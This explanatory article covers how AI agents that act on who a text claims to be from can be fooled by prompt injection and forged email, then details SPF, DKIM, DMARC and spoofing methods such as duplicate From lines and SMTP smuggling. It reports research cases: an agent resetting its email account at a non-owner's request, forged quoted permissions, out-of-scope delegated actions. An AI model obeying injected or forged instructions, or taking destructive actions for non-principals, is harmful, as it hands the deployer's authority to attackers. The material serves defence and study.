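# AI agents and forged authorship: security decisions that rest on who a text claims to be from

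## Why an agent's rules depend on who wrote a text

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. While a chatbot only replies with text, an agent can also search an inbox, edit a customer's record or start a payment, and it can take many such steps in a row without anyone approving each one. The term has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to do goal-directed work for a user. An agent's principals are the parties whose instructions it should follow, normally the user and the company that deployed it.

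The company's standing instructions, the user's request and an email that the agent has just opened all reach the model as one long sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), which the model continues. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text in material the agent will read, so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, which engineers fixed by passing commands and data separately, so that the database engine can never execute the data. David C doubts that language models will get an equivalent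 fix, because a model only predicts the next token and does not inherently distinguish instructions from data.

People send each other instructions by email, ticket and chat, and acting on them is much of the work that companies want agents to do. An agent that ignored every instruction it read couldn't do this work, so developers give agents rules that depend on who wrote the text. For example, an agent may be told to obey only its owner, to issue a refund if a supervisor approved it, or to process mail only from trusted senders. The Frontier Model Forum suggests the trusted-sender rule as one way to limit the damage from injected email.

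In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents email accounts, chat and a command line, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. One researcher, who did not own the agent named Ash, told it a made-up password in confidence and then pressed it to delete the email that mentioned the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it offered resetting the whole email account as an option. She approved twice, and Ash reset the account and lost access to its mail. A working rule that reserved destructive actions for the owner would have stopped her.

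### Claim and evidence

An authorship-based exception is a rule that lets an agent do more, or check less, when a text appears to come from a trusted author. For example, an AI accounts assistant at a manufacturing company might read the finance inbox, match invoices to orders, keep the supplier records and answer routine questions from anybody. But it changes a supplier's bank details only if the finance director wrote the request. The restriction makes sense because whoever can change those details decides where the next payment goes.

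Write m for the incoming text, X for the action and T for the set of trusted authors, which here contains one person. The company wants this rule:

> Allow X if author(m) is in T.

The assistant cannot run it, because nothing it receives contains author(m). It receives a claim about the author, such as the name at the foot of an email, and perhaps some evidence for the claim, such as a sending address or an account number. (Any piece of data from which an agent infers the author is an identity signal.) So the rule that actually runs is a different one:

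> Allow X if claim(m) is in T and evidence(m) passes the check.

The two rules mostly give the same result on honest mail. They give different results when m names the finance director and passes the check but someone else wrote it, which is what a spoofer tries to achieve. They also differ when the director writes from a new phone and the assistant refuses her request because her message fails the check.

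Sometimes a developer specifies no check, and the agent relies on the claim alone. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) explains that this cannot work because a statement of authority inside untrusted content is just more tokens, which the attacker controls. Inside knowledge does not prove the claim either. In the experiments of *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), a model that had accepted a user's claim to be its developer then reported what it said were its own hidden settings, which the researchers had not confirmed against the running software. Two of the models, Qwen and Mistral, denied that the new status unlocked anything, so the claim changed the conversation without changing anyone's access, but an agent with real tools acts on the conversation.

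In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) turn the intended rule into a general definition. At each moment the system has a set of authenticated sources, and "source authorization" holds if every input that acted as an instruction came from that set. Testing this requires one function to find which inputs caused an action and another to trace each input to its source. They treat both functions as ideals that real systems only approximate.

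The paper gives an example similar to the finance director's. A cooking assistant is ordering ingredients, and the recipe page contains a line telling it which payment card to use. Paying for ingredients is part of the task, so the action passes a test of whether it suits the task. The only problem is that the choice of card came from the recipe page. Read literally, the combined formula later in the paper would allow this, because it waives the source condition whenever the action serves the task. Updating supplier records is likewise part of the accounts assistant's ordinary work, so a forged change of bank details would also pass the test.

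### Four questions that "who wrote this?" runs together

When someone at the company asks whether the finance director wrote the request, they could mean any of these:

1. Which account or server sent the text?
2. Who controls that account?
3. Who composed the words?
4. May that person order this action?

Technical checks mostly verify the sending account or server. For email, the standard checks are SPF, DKIM and DMARC, which test whether the domain named in a message authorized it. A pass shows, at most, that the request came through the company's own mail system.

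Checking an email's sending address does not establish who wrote it. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024), a public notice about payment fraud by email, describes criminals who often work from genuine business accounts they have taken over. An email they write from such an account passes every check on the sending address, because it did come from that address.

Knowing who sent an email doesn't establish who wrote all of it, because emails quote other people. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) had an attacking model try to make an email assistant send a reply when its user had asked only for reading and summaries. The attacker's most common successful tactic was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it further down the thread. In one case, the assistant recognised the plain version of an email as a prompt injection,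 but when the attacker moved the same permission into a forged quotation, the assistant treated it as something the user had "explicitly stated". The attack involved no access to the user's account, and the sender didn't need to hide their own address.

Even when a text really comes from the person it names, that person may lack the authority to make the request. Siu and colleagues handle authority separately from authentication, using a permission graph that records which source may reach which resource. For example, an agent should refuse an employee's request for everyone's salaries even after authenticating her. Agents enforce such limits poorly even without an attacker. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian let agents carry out a colleague's requests within a certain scope, then had the same colleague ask for something outside it. With no earlier requests to go by, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out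 29.9% of the out-of-scope requests, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. After a series of ordinary requests had shown what the delegation covered, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The user in these tests had never specified what the colleague could not ask for, and people delegate in offices the same way.

### The confused deputy

Security researchers knew a version of this problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the incident that gave it its name. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run). The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same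 directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

The compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and it could not mark which one it was using for which file. Hardy finds no single line of code at fault. A privileged program that uses its privileges for the wrong party is called a confused deputy. Tymshare first let the program switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it, so that customers could pass on only the rights they had.

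The accounts assistant fits the description. It has the company's permission to edit supplier records, and it reads mail from anyone who has the address. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces a similar case. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on that the user asked only for a summary. The finance agent presents a valid credential to the payment system, which checks it and pays. Each component has authenticated the one before it, but none can detect that the request began with a stranger's email.

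Siu and colleagues use "confused deputy" only when a genuine, authenticated user gets an agent to do something that user is not allowed to do. David C applies the term to prompt injection generally, and calls language models "inherently confusable" because, unlike Hardy's compiler, they cannot be rebuilt to keep two authorities apart. The broader usage suits forged authorship better, since a forger tries to get the agent to use the company's authority as if it were serving the company.

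### One forgery in a thousand

The FBI received 24,768 complaints in 2025 about business email compromise, its name for this kind of fraud, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Reported losses came to $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. In its definition, the FBI singles out firms that work with suppliers or regularly pay by wire transfer. AI agents now handle such emails and payments. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that a company which gives one AI access to email, procurement and payments can reduce decades of financial controls to a single identity. In a December 2026 commentary for RUSI, a London security think tank, titled *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, Arzu Abbasova writes that fraudsters now need to fool only the AI, and that regulation has yet to catch up.

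Suppose the accounts assistant receives 1,000 genuine requests from the finance director in a year, and one forgery. If it accepts everything, it decides 1,000 of 1,001 cases correctly, which is 99.9% accuracy, but the company loses the money. A stricter assistant that catches the forgery but wrongly holds up twenty genuine requests is 98.0% accurate, and its mistakes result in twenty phone calls and some irritation. Anyone choosing between the two on accuracy alone would pick the assistant that pays the forger.

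Weighting errors by the harm they cause partly fixes this, but a forger also chooses the supplier, the wording and the day, and can try again. A test on ordinary forgeries therefore measures only how the assistant handles those. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email assistant sent an unauthorised reply to only 0.67% of the emails in a fixed test set. An attacker that could revise its emails, with up to 45 tries per scenario, succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. Repeated tries explain little of that increase, since 45 independent tries at 0.67% would succeed at least once about 26% of the time. The attacker's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases.

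That attacker had advantages a real one might lack, including a copy of the assistant's instructions and a judge's comments on each failure. But the best emails written against Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked without revision in 63.3% of attempts against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro.

Even an assistant that is better at reading emails cannot spot a forgery that matches a genuine request in everything it can observe. It must accept both with the same probability, p, so its chance of obeying the forger, p, and its chance of refusing the director, 1 − p, always add up to 1. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove this for any policy, including one that decides partly by chance. For example, an assistant that refused one such request in a hundred at random would turn away about ten of the director's 1,000 requests and still accept the forgery 99 times out of 100.

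The theorem is conditional, as they stress, and does not show that a perfect match exists in every deployment. New evidence, such as a trusted verifier's answer, can also break the tie. The security of the exception therefore depends on evidence(m), and in particular on whether a forger can produce it too.

### The case for trusting authors

An agent can't really do without exceptions based on authorship, because it has to trust someone to give it work. Even the rule "follow my user and nobody else" makes an exception for one author, the person typing into the agent's own window.

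Narrowing the list to that one person also has a drawback. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an emailed request for a travel refund that mentions that the department head has approved it. An agent that disregards whatever it reads in email will ignore the approval even if it is real, and the traveller will wait for money the company has already agreed to pay. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that restricting an agent's scope can make it less useful, and leaves deployers to weigh restriction against usefulness.

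Removing the agent's exception doesn't stop the forged email either. If the accounts assistant may never change bank details on the finance director's word, the request goes to a clerk, who reads the same message with the same name at the bottom. People who believed such messages presumably account for most of the $3.05 billion in losses the FBI reported.

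## SPF, DKIM and DMARC: what they check and how widely they are used

Before a clerk or an accounts assistant reads an email with the finance director's name at the bottom, a mail server has usually tested where the email came from. Email began without any such test. Mail servers have passed messages to each other since 1982 using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which lets the sending machine fill in whatever sender address it likes. Three later additions, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, allow the receiving server to compare a message with records that a domain's owner has published. (The domain is the part of an address after the @.)

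### One email, two sender addresses

Suppose the finance director is Ruth Hale and her company's domain is northmill.example. An outside vendor hosts the assistant's mailbox, so her request has to cross the internet. Here is an invented, shortened version of what the vendor's server receives:

```
Connecting server:  192.0.2.25
MAIL FROM:          <bounces@mail.northmill.example>

DKIM-Signature:     d=northmill.example; s=key1;
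                    h=from:to:subject; bh=...; b=...
From:               Ruth Hale <ruth.hale@northmill.example>
To:                 accounts@assistant.example
Subject:            New bank details for Kestrel Tools
```

The MAIL FROM line gives the envelope sender, the address that the two servers exchange during delivery and that receives any failure notice. The From line is the header From, which a mail program shows to the reader, and "Ruth Hale" is its display name. SMTP does not require the two addresses to match. Honest senders often use different ones, as Northmill does here to collect its failure notices at a separate subdomain.

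Northmill has also put three records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory in which computers look up domain names:

```
mail.northmill.example              v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.16/28 -all
key1._domainkey.northmill.example   v=DKIM1; p=(public key)
_dmarc.northmill.example            v=DMARC1; p=reject
```

**SPF** checks whether the connecting server is authorised to send mail for a domain. The vendor's server fetches the SPF record for the envelope sender's domain, mail.northmill.example. The record lists sixteen internet addresses, 192.0.2.16 to 192.0.2.31, and ends with "-all", which marks every other address as unauthorised. Hale's server connected from 192.0.2.25, so SPF passes. As Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck explain in *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), an owner can also end the record with "~all", which gives unlisted servers a milder "softfail". An "include" entry brings in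 another organisation's list, so a company that sends through a cloud provider can authorise all the provider's servers at once. SPF does not check the From line or the text of the message.

**DKIM** checks a signature. Northmill's server computed a hash of the message body (a short value that changes if the text changes) and put it in the field marked "bh". It then used a private key to sign that hash and the headers listed under "h". The vendor's server finds the matching public key in the DNS, using the domain and key name in the signature. It then verifies the signature and recomputes the hash. If both checks pass, a system holding Northmill's private key signed this message, and nobody has since changed the signed parts.

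An email with a forged From line can pass both SPF and DKIM. A forger can register crook.example, list a rented server in the domain's SPF record and sign the email with the domain's DKIM key. Both checks then pass for crook.example, whatever name and address the forger typed into the From line. *Forward Pass* (2023), a study of email forwarding, notes that DKIM does not compare the signing domain with the domain in the From line.

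**DMARC** makes that comparison. Let F be the domain in the header From, and let A be the set of domains that the message has authenticated: the envelope sender's domain if SPF passed, and the signing domain of every valid DKIM signature. If F has a DMARC record, the rule is:

> DMARC passes if at least one domain in A aligns with F.

By default, DMARC uses relaxed alignment, which requires only that the two domains share an organisational domain, so mail.northmill.example aligns with northmill.example. Strict alignment requires them to be identical. A message passes DMARC if either SPF or DKIM passes with an aligned domain, so it can fail SPF and still pass with a valid, aligned DKIM signature.

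The record also contains a policy for mail that fails. With "none", the owner expresses no preference and usually only collects reports on who is sending in the domain's name. With "quarantine", the owner tells receivers to treat such mail as suspicious, which usually means putting it in the spam folder. With "reject", the owner declares that the use of the domain is invalid. The receiver still makes the final decision. If F has no DMARC record, there is no verdict.

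Here is how the rule works out for Hale's request and for three other messages with the same From line:

| Message | SPF | DKIM | Aligned domain | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, sent directly | pass for mail.northmill.example | pass for northmill.example | both | pass |
| Crude forgery from a rented server | pass for crook.example | no signature | none | fail |
| Genuine, forwarded unchanged | fail | pass for northmill.example | northmill.example | pass |
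| Genuine, sent through a mailing list that adds a footer | pass for lists.example | fail | none | fail |

The forger could put mail.northmill.example in the envelope too, but SPF would then fail because the rented server is not among the sixteen addresses. The forgery fails DMARC either way, and so does the fourth message, which Hale really wrote.

### What a pass proves

Under the current DMARC standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, edited by Herr and Levine (2026), a pass indicates only that the domain's owner authorised the use of that domain in the message's From line.

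The check does not cover the part of the address before the @. If Northmill's mail system lets a colleague or a badly configured office scanner send as ruth.hale@northmill.example, the message passes just as Hale's own would. Northmill is responsible for preventing one employee from using another's address, and the vendor cannot tell from the verdict whether it does.

DMARC also doesn't check the display name, so a stranger can pass it using their own domain while displaying "Ruth Hale". If the pass is based on DKIM, the signature shows that nobody has altered the signed content. If it is based on SPF alone, the receiver has checked only the connecting server, and the text could have been altered.

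In the accounts assistant's rule on bank details, DMARC can add at most one fact to evidence(m), which is that the message used Northmill's domain with Northmill's permission. The assistant would need other evidence that the sender was Hale and not someone else Northmill allows to send mail.

S/MIME is a standard that lets individual users sign messages to each other. DMARC's designers considered it but rejected it. It serves a different purpose from a domain check, and each recipient needs a reliable way to get the sender's key, a requirement that Herr and Levine describe as often a "showstopper". S/MIME is common in some sectors, such as government, but not on the internet at large.

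### Why forwarding and mailing lists break the checks

SPF authenticates the last server to hand over the message. Suppose Hale writes to payments@group.example, an old address that automatically forwards to the assistant. The forwarding server keeps her envelope sender but connects from its own internet address, which isn't on Northmill's list, so SPF fails. *SoK* (2018), a survey of email security, explains that the forwarder can put its own domain in the envelope instead. SPF then passes, but for a domain that doesn't align with the From line. Her DKIM signature usually survives because the forwarder doesn't change the message. The standard therefore forbids domains with a "reject" policy from relying on SPF alone.

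Mailing lists cause more problems because most of them edit the messages they forward. A list might add a footer with its name and an unsubscribe link, which changes the body and invalidates the DKIM signature. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (Hu, Peng and Wang, 2017) reports one university administrator's complaint that even rewrapping a message's lines, which doesn't change its meaning, was enough to break the signature.

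If Northmill's policy is "reject", receivers may refuse genuine messages that Hale sends through such a list. The list's software can then treat the bounces as a sign that a subscriber's address no longer works and remove it, so a colleague at another company can lose a subscription because of Northmill's policy.

List operators have responded by rewriting the From line. Some substitute the list's own address, and others encode the original one, so that Hale's might become ruth.hale=northmill.example@lists.example. The message can then pass DMARC, but for the list's domain rather than Hale's. An agent that looks for Hale's exact address will not find it, and one that decodes the new address is relying on the list to have identified the sender correctly. Herr and Levine report that all mailing-list software now includes some workaround of this sort.

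The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) is designed to preserve the results of authentication checks when a message is forwarded. A forwarder that uses ARC checks the message on arrival, records the results in new headers, signs the message, and then signs the ARC headers, including any from earlier forwarders. The final receiver can then see that DKIM passed before a mailing list added its footer. But the receiver has to trust the list, because a dishonest forwarder could sign false results, so ARC helps most when the receiver already knows which forwarders to trust.

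Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, have been designing a successor to DKIM called DKIM2. Each server that handles a message would sign it together with the envelope addresses for that step, and a server that edits the text would record how to undo the edit. A later receiver could then reconstruct what Hale sent and check Northmill's original signature without trusting the list's account of it. According to Herr and Levine, no method of carrying unmodified From lines through mailing lists was in wide use as of May 2026.

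### What changed in 2026

The IETF published the revised DMARC standard in three documents on 20 May 2026. RFC 9989 describes the protocol, and RFCs 9990 and 9991 cover its reports (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, dmarc.org, 2026). They replace a 2015 text that the industry had long treated as the standard, although it had only informational status.

One change is to how a receiver decides whether mail.northmill.example and northmill.example belong together. Receivers used to consult a list of public suffixes, endings such as .com and .co.uk under which unrelated parties can register names. The old text did not specify which list to use or how often to update it, so two receivers could disagree. Under the new method, the "DNS Tree Walk", the receiver looks for DMARC records at successively shorter names. For Northmill it would try mail.northmill.example, then northmill.example,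 then example, and normally settle on the shortest name that has a record. A limit of eight queries stops an attacker from tying up the receiver with very long names. As long as some receivers still use the old method, results can differ between receivers. A domain owner can avoid this by requiring strict alignment and publishing a record for every domain it uses in From lines.

Domain owners can now also set a separate policy for subdomains that do not exist, such as payments.northmill.example, if a forger made it up. The new standard drops a setting that asked receivers to apply the policy to only a percentage of failing mail, because receivers had applied it reliably only at 0% and 100%. A test flag replaces it. The working group debated removing SPF from DMARC, because an overly broad SPF record can produce passes that the owner never intended, but it could not agree.

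The advice on "reject" matters most for Northmill. Herr and Levine say that domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish that policy. An owner who still wants to should first spend at least a month on "none" and just as long on "quarantine", comparing what happens to the mail. They also tell receivers never to reject a message solely because of the owner's "reject" policy. A receiver with no other information should handle the failure as if the policy were "quarantine".

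The standard thus discourages ordinary companies from publishing the record that would protect Hale's address most strongly. Northmill could instead send payment instructions from a subdomain used for nothing else, and publish "reject" there. It would still need to configure the assistant to refuse payment instructions from the main domain.

### Why owners were slow to publish records

*Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (Hu and Wang, 2018) reports an October 2017 scan of the million most popular websites in the Alexa ranking. It found a valid SPF record for 45.0% of the domains and a valid DMARC record for 4.6%. Most of the DMARC records had the policy "none", and only 0.6% of all the domains had "reject". The scan could not cover DKIM because a domain's public key is stored under a name that the owner chooses ("key1" in Northmill's case), and an outsider learns that name only from a signed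 message.

The European Commission later paid for a much wider count. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse Technical Report* (Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues, 2022) covered about 247 million domains, with data from the second quarter of 2021. It found SPF records for 31.4% of them and DMARC records for 3.3%. About half of the DMARC records had the policy "none". It also found 200,362 domains whose SPF records authorised every address on the internet to send their mail.

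In 2017, Hu and colleagues wrote to the administrators of 4,000 popular domains to find out why so few owners had acted. Nine agreed to take part, so their answers illustrate the reasons but don't show how common each one was. The administrators most often mentioned technical defects, especially the failures with forwarding and mailing lists. They considered the protocols helpful but incomplete, and some were waiting to see whether enough others would adopt them. Deployment was harder for organisations that used cloud email or had many departments and services sending in their name, because they had to find every legitimate sender before they could set a strict policy.

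Their other reason was economic. Publishing a record mainly helps other people's servers protect their own users. One university administrator said he was "not motivated to set up SPF" for his own domain, but did want the domains that wrote to his users to have it. There was also no penalty for having no records, since receivers generally accepted a domain's mail unless something else looked wrong. Banks and social networks were an exception because criminals often impersonate them, which gives them a reputation to protect.

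The administrators' own services followed the same pattern. The researchers could measure how eight of them handled incoming mail, and seven of those ran all three checks. Only three of the services published both SPF and DMARC records.

### The bulk-sender rules

Google and Yahoo introduced authentication requirements for bulk senders in February 2024. Google's stricter rules apply to anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders must set up SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record and use a From domain that aligns with the domain used for SPF or DKIM. Yahoo's requirements are similar, and Microsoft followed in May 2025 for large senders to its consumer services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail. Businesses now benefit from publishing a DMARC record because ignoring the rules risks losing access to a large share of their customers' inboxes, although the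 rules accept a DMARC policy of "none".

According to EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026), the share of the 1.8 million most popular domains with a valid DMARC record rose from 29.1% in 2023 to 47.7% in 2025 and 52.1% in 2026. Most of the increase came between 2023 and 2025, a period that includes the start of Google's and Yahoo's rules. In a March 2026 announcement, the company, which sells DMARC software, counted 937,931 domains with a record. Of these, 411,935 had a policy of "quarantine" or "reject", which is 22.9% of the whole list and 44% of the domains with a record.

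These figures fit the theory that the rules got many owners to do the minimum. They can't isolate the rules' effect, because there is no comparison group of domains outside the rules and other requirements arrived in the same years. BetaNews' *Less than eight percent of top domains implement the toughest DMARC protection* credits both the three providers' mandates and PCI DSS, the payment card security standard. Its headline comes from an earlier EasyDMARC count, in which 7.7% of the 1.8 million domains had a "reject" policy.

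A government order produced a faster change among a smaller group. In 2017 the United States told its civilian federal agencies to adopt all three protocols within a year and to move to "reject". DMARC adoption rose from about 14% of the agencies' domains to over 91% in eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a study comparing email authentication rules in several countries. The agencies had to comply by a deadline, and the order covered a known list of organisations. Private companies rarely face all of those conditions, though very large ones often publish DMARC records anyway. EasyDMARC found records at 475 of the Fortune 500, and policies of "quarantine" or "reject" at more than 80% of the companies.

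### How many domains have records in 2026

Estimates of how widely these protocols are used depend heavily on which domains a scan includes. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) covers all 5.5 million domains in the Tranco list, a popularity ranking made for researchers. Palisade, another email company, scanned only the top of that list in August, observing 99,300 domains according to a post for the Internet Society. Palisade's *State of DMARC 2026* (2026) counts 57,691 with a valid DMARC record, about 58%. All the recent figures below except those of Czybik and colleagues come from companies that sell email security. These companies have an interest in alarming numbers, but anyone can repeat the DNS lookups.

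| Scan | Data from | Domains | SPF | DMARC | Quarantine or reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Wang | October 2017 | Alexa top 1 million | 45.0% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Bayer and colleagues | Second quarter 2021 | about 247 million | 31.4% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Czybik and colleagues | January to May 2023 | 12.8 million popular domains | 56.5% | | |
| DMARCguard | 27 February 2026 | 5.5 million on the Tranco list | 56.0% | 30.4% | 12.8% |
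| EasyDMARC | 2026 | top 1.8 million | | 52.1% | 22.9% |
| Palisade | August 2026 | 99,300 of the Tranco top 100,000 | | 58% | 37% |

*Percentages are shares of all the domains scanned. The last column for Bayer and colleagues and both figures for Palisade are calculated from their counts. A blank means that no figure is given here.*

Among the 2026 scans, shorter lists had higher adoption. The second scan included vast numbers of little-used domains, so the fall in SPF between the first two rows does not mean that owners were deleting their records. Many domains in these lists send no mail. In 2017, about a fifth of the Alexa million had no mail server for receiving messages. Hu and Wang argue that such domains need records too, since a forger can still put them in a From line. Their example was office.com, which then hosted Microsoft's product pages and did not receive mail.

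Counting records without a fixed list is even less reliable. *DMARC policy growth 2020 through 2025*, a statistics page on dmarc.org, describes surges of up to millions of new records in a quarter, most of which often disappeared over the following quarters. A single operator can cause such a surge by publishing one wildcard record that answers for tens of thousands of seemingly random names.

Counting messages gives a much higher figure than counting domains. DMARCguard's *DMARC Enforcement Gap* (2026) cites Cloudflare, which handles email for many companies, as reporting that 88.99% of messages passed DMARC in the first quarter of 2026. This is compatible with the 30.4% in the table because a few large senders produce much of the world's mail. An assistant reading a finance inbox may therefore see a DMARC pass on most messages but no verdict on an email from a small supplier that has never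 published a DMARC record.

SPF records vary widely in how many addresses they authorise. Northmill's authorises sixteen, but Czybik and colleagues found that 34.7% of domains allowed more than 100,000 addresses to send in their name, which makes forgery easier. They emailed 111,951 operators about faulty or inadequate records, and a new scan two weeks later showed that owners had corrected 3.3% of the entries.

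### What receiving servers do with a failure

A strict policy protects Hale's address only where receivers run the checks and act on the result. Hu and Wang tested 35 popular email services, including Gmail, Yahoo Mail and iCloud. They opened an account at each one and sent it forged emails from their own server, varying the domain they impersonated and other details of the message. Some forged email reached the inbox at 33 of the services. Services that ran all three checks still let forgeries through when the impersonated domain had no records or only a weak policy. Only nine services showed any warning on forged email that they let through.

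Those tests took place years before the bulk-sender rules, so the figure of 33 is weak evidence of how the same services behave in 2026. Services still have a reason to deliver mail that fails DMARC, because blocking all of it would also block genuine mail from lists and forwarders, and users would complain. The current standard leaves the choice to the receiver, so the vendor hosting the accounts assistant's mailbox may deliver a message that has failed DMARC, even though Northmill's policy is "reject".

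## How forged or misleading email passes the checks

Mail services have become stricter about messages that fail authentication. Shen, Wang and colleagues repeated Hu and Wang's tests on 30 services for *Weak Links in Authentication Chains* (2020). Of these, 23 rejected email that failed SPF or DMARC, and the other seven put it in the spam folder. A forger writing to Northmill's accounts assistant therefore has a better chance with a message that passes authentication.

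Forged or misleading email passes the checks in three main ways. Two programs can read the same message differently, so the server checks one address and the reader sees another. A mail provider can let people send mail under a domain's name when the domain's owner never meant to authorise them. Or every check can give the right answer, but the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it.

### When two programs read one message differently

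The email format requires exactly one From line. Much software accepts a message with two, and different programs may then choose different ones. Shen and colleagues used this to send an email that appeared to come from PayPal:

1. They logged in to their own Yahoo account and sent a message with two From lines. The first contained their own address and the second contained admin@paypal.com.
2. Yahoo did not let users send under someone else's address. But it compared only the first From line with the envelope sender, found that they matched, and sent the message.
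3. Apple's iCloud server also used the first From line for DMARC, so the message passed for yahoo.com.
4. iCloud's webmail displayed the second From line, and the reader saw admin@paypal.com.

iCloud never consulted PayPal's DMARC record, so no policy that PayPal could publish would have prevented this.

The study covered 23 email programs, 22 public email services with more than a billion users, five business services and three mail systems that the researchers ran themselves. The researchers tried 14 techniques, nine of them new, and every service and program was vulnerable to at least one. The Korean service Daum was vulnerable to one, Gmail to two and 163.com to ten.

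In the delivery tests, the researchers counted a technique as successful only if its message reached the inbox, not the spam folder, in all three attempts. They used harmless text from real emails so that spam filters would not react to the content. The results therefore show which techniques got past authentication, but a filter that reads the text might still have caught a fraudulent payment request.

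Combinations worked best because most single techniques defeated only one check. For example, leaving the envelope sender empty could change an SPF result from "fail" to "none", but the message still failed DMARC. Providers had already blocked most of the single techniques that defeated all three checks, but a forger could still send from a provider with lax checks on outgoing mail to one with lax checks on incoming mail. Yandex refused to send messages with ambiguous headers but tolerated them in incoming mail, while Yahoo did roughly the opposite.

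Programs inside a single mail server can also interpret the same message differently. Chen, Paxson and Jiang (2020), in *Composition Kills*, found 18 techniques for getting past the checks and tested them on ten email providers and 19 email programs. Six of the providers had this kind of inconsistency within their own servers. In Gmail, one component verified DKIM signatures and another looked up the public keys in the DNS. The researchers put a special character in the name of the key. The lookup component stopped reading at that character and fetched a key from the researchers' domain, while the signature component treated the key as belonging to facebook.com. Gmail then displayed the message as signed by facebook.com.

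All ten providers were vulnerable to mismatches between the server and the program that displays the mail. Chen and colleagues blame the number of sender fields in an email, the complicated syntax of the From line, and a tradition of accepting malformed messages so that mail gets through. The checks were added late and piecemeal. *Forward Pass* explains that their designers had to fit them around existing email systems and that each check deals with a slightly different threat.

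Rejecting every message with unusual headers would remove much of the problem, but providers worry about losing genuine mail. Mail.ru told Chen and colleagues that it saw too many valid messages with such headers to block them all. The researchers also suggested that the server pass the address it verified to the email program, so that the program does not have to work it out again.

Providers have fixed some of these flaws. Apple fixed the iCloud problems that Shen and colleagues reported, and Google fixed the key-lookup flaw as soon as it learned of the problem. Microsoft disregarded Chen and colleagues' report because the attacks relied on deceiving people, and it did not count that as a security vulnerability. Yahoo confirmed Shen and colleagues' findings but saw no immediate risk.

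CERT/CC's *Authenticated SMTP users may spoof other identities* (2025), a notice from an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned that a From line with two addresses could still get a misleading message past all three checks. It listed 56 vendors, marking Microsoft as affected and most as "unknown". Google said it was planning changes.

### SMTP smuggling

When one mail server delivers to another, it sends commands and then the text of the message. A line containing only a full stop ends the text, and the sending server can then start another message. The standard requires every line to end with two invisible characters, a carriage return and a line feed. Some receiving servers also accepted other line endings, and SEC Consult's *SMTP Smuggling* (2023) showed how a forger could exploit this.

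Suppose Northmill moves its email to a large provider and lists the provider's servers in its SPF record. A forger opens an ordinary account with the same provider and writes an email whose text includes a full stop on a line with a non-standard ending, followed by the commands for a second email from ruth.hale@northmill.example.

The provider's server does not recognise the end mark, so it sends everything as one message. The receiving server does recognise it, so it ends the first message there and executes the rest as commands, much as a database executes injected data in SQL injection. Those commands produce a second email with Hale's address in both the envelope and the From line. That email arrived from a server on Northmill's list, so SPF passes with an aligned domain, and DMARC passes too.

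SEC Consult, a security consultancy, found that the provider GMX and its parent company Ionos let such messages out, which exposed about 1.35 million domains to spoofing. In the same way, Microsoft's Exchange Online exposed millions more, including microsoft.com and mastercard.com. In a test on itself, the consultancy successfully sent its human resources address an email that appeared to come from its chief executive. The attack also needed a receiving server that accepted the false end mark. Few large email providers accepted it, but Postfix and Sendmail, two widely used mail server programs, did so by default.

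GMX fixed its servers in August 2023, within two weeks of the report, and Microsoft had fixed Exchange Online by mid-October. Cisco's email security gateway by default converted stray line-ending characters into standard ones, which could turn a false end mark into a real one. Cisco called this a feature and refused to change it. The standards partly support each side, because they forbid senders to transmit the stray characters and receivers to treat them as the end of a message. SEC Consult changed the setting on its own Cisco gateway, and CERT-EU's *SMTP Smuggling Vulnerability in CISCO Secure Email Gateway* (2023) advised other customers to change theirs.

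SEC Consult later admitted that, before publishing, it had misjudged how many other products were affected. Postfix's developers had to produce a fix in the week before Christmas. Wietse Venema, who created Postfix, warned that the quick fix stopped only the published form of the attack. The full fix would come too late for most sites, which make no changes to their systems over the holidays.

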